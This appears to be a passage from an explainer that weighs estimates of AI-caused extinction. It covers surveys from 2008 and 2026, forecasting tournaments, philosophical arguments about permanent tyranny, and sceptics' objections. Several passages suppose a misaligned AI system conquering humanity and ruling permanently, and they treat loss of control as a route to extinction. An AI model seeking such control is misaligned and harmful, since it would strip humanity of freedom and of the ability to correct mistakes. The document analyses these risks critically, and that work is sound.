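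The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND, that a future AI system would have no reason to limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, for example, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, before the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

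One reader complained that this moved the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The reply was that control makes extinction much easier, because a ruler can order some people to kill others, as many genocides have shown. That is a good reason to treat loss of control as a route to extinction. The Dutch example is less convincing. The German army had already invaded when the bombs fell, and the occupation ended after five years because countries that Germany had not conquered ended it. An AI system that ruled the whole world would face no such enemies, but it would first have to defeat them all.

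Permanent conquest could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. A permanent tyranny would let those generations exist but could take away most of what makes their future valuable, such as freedom and the chance to correct mistakes. It could therefore be worse for humanity's long-term future than a disaster that killed billions but left survivors free to rebuild.

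Other work does include this outcome. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name authoritarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can remove, as one of the main sources of catastrophic risk. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human disempowerment separately from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the ability to recover as one factor in how severe a disaster is.

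For a tyranny to be permanent, though, its yearly risk of falling would have to stay extremely low. If a worldwide tyranny had a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 years but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. For a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 14,000. Past tyrants have died, lost wars, or found that their soldiers would no longer obey. AI might remove some of those weaknesses ("How a small group could use AI to seize a state" discusses soldiers' obedience), but nobody has shown that it could remove them all for thousands of years.

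### A conference survey from 2008

RAND's team did not give a probability for extinction, but many other people have. Sandberg and Bostrom used an informal questionnaire at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers from their report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

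| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the greatest extinction threat, and respondents thought them ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. Drexler and Phoenix had also ranked weapons above accidents four years earlier. The AI estimates are odd because the chance of a billion deaths equals the chance of extinction. Respondents apparently thought that a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For nuclear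 war, the chance of extinction was a tenth of the chance of a billion deaths, which fits RAND's later view that some people would survive.

These figures are best read as a record of opinion in 2008. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to worry about them, and the programme included Treder and Phoenix on the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The medians are also hard to reconcile, because the estimate for extinction through nanotechnology weapons is higher than the estimate for extinction through all wars, although any use of weapons on that scale would most likely be a war. Several respondents named totalitarian world government as a danger missing from the list.

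### A panel of 272 specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a more careful method called a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 of the experts completed all three. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, though each expert gave probabilities only for the kinds they knew about. For each of those risks, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

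They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no further steps against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
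| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Malicious use, which falls mostly under "weapons and cyberattacks", ranks above misaligned systems in both futures. By average severity, it tied for first with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, while misalignment was outside the top five. It was also the risk experts most often put among their three greatest concerns, at 27%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if they had chosen at random.

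But the difference between malicious use and misalignment is small. The confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures, and it is unclear how much of their estimate the experts assigned to each. The experts also answered before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and might have given higher estimates for misalignment after it.

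In this study, an outcome is "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, a threshold far below extinction. A swarm of agents that did the damage Amodei predicted would pass it without killing anyone. Permanent authoritarian rule also counts as catastrophic, although Saeri and colleagues accept that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They also note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, of up to 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of catastrophe by 2030.

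### What such estimates are worth

Selection affects every survey of this kind, because people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer, and someone who has spent years on one danger may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and found others through public self-nomination and professional contacts. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers also warn against combining the risks, because the categories overlap and one disaster could belong to several of them. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, which would make the chance of at least one catastrophe 85% or more if those risks were independent.

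The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, just over half of those asked gave a chance of 10% or more that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which are two very different outcomes. Other participants answered a broader question about AI causing the same outcomes in any way. Their median answer should have been higher, but it was 5%, compared with 10% for the narrower question.

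Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists "probability of doom" estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, estimated 10% to 20% and said that anybody who makes such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

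Nobody has a track record at predicting extinction, and even waiting until 2100 would hardly help to judge forecasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by then at 5% and another puts it at 0.5%. They give survival a 95% and a 99.5% chance, so humanity's survival would be only slight evidence in favor of the second forecaster.

In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events, put it at about 0.4%. The organisers also asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this about a 2% chance and specialists about 9%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially the superforecasters.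 This is a reason to distrust very low estimates of extinction risk that assume slow progress, but it provides little evidence about whether a highly capable AI system would kill everyone.

The surveys are more useful for learning which dangers worry specialists, and how much they think precautions would help, than for estimating the probability of extinction. RAND's approach is useful because people can check whether a claimed obstacle exists.

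### Science fiction and recruitment

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told ABC News that the arguments for AI doom "don't really hold water". He called the scenarios "sci-fi" and thought they appealed to AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. Others suspect that companies use the scenarios to make their work seem more important.

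The charge about motives is plausible, though motives alone can't show whether a warning is true. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is extremely powerful, which may attract staff and investors. But it also has reasons to play down the danger, because frightened voters may demand regulation. Axios points out that shareholders and investors press AI companies to build quickly.

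*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that many of those giving the warning do not work for AI companies. It cites a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement, but so did Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. Their independence answers the charge of recruitment, but it doesn't show that they are right, since independent experts can share the same mistaken assumptions.

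Jacob Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as recruitment. He left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, and he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". He also admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", which is much of what the sceptics complain about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* answers that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but threats that never happen can also be hard to conceive of, so people who warn of extinction still need to explain how it could happen.

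Some sceptics rely on the limits of the technology. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued in 2025 that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. Progress in 2026 has made that argument out of date. The better sceptical argument is now the one from Vermeer's team, that it would be hard to reach and kill the last few thousand people and to keep machines running without humans. That argument does not depend on AI companies having exaggerated anything.
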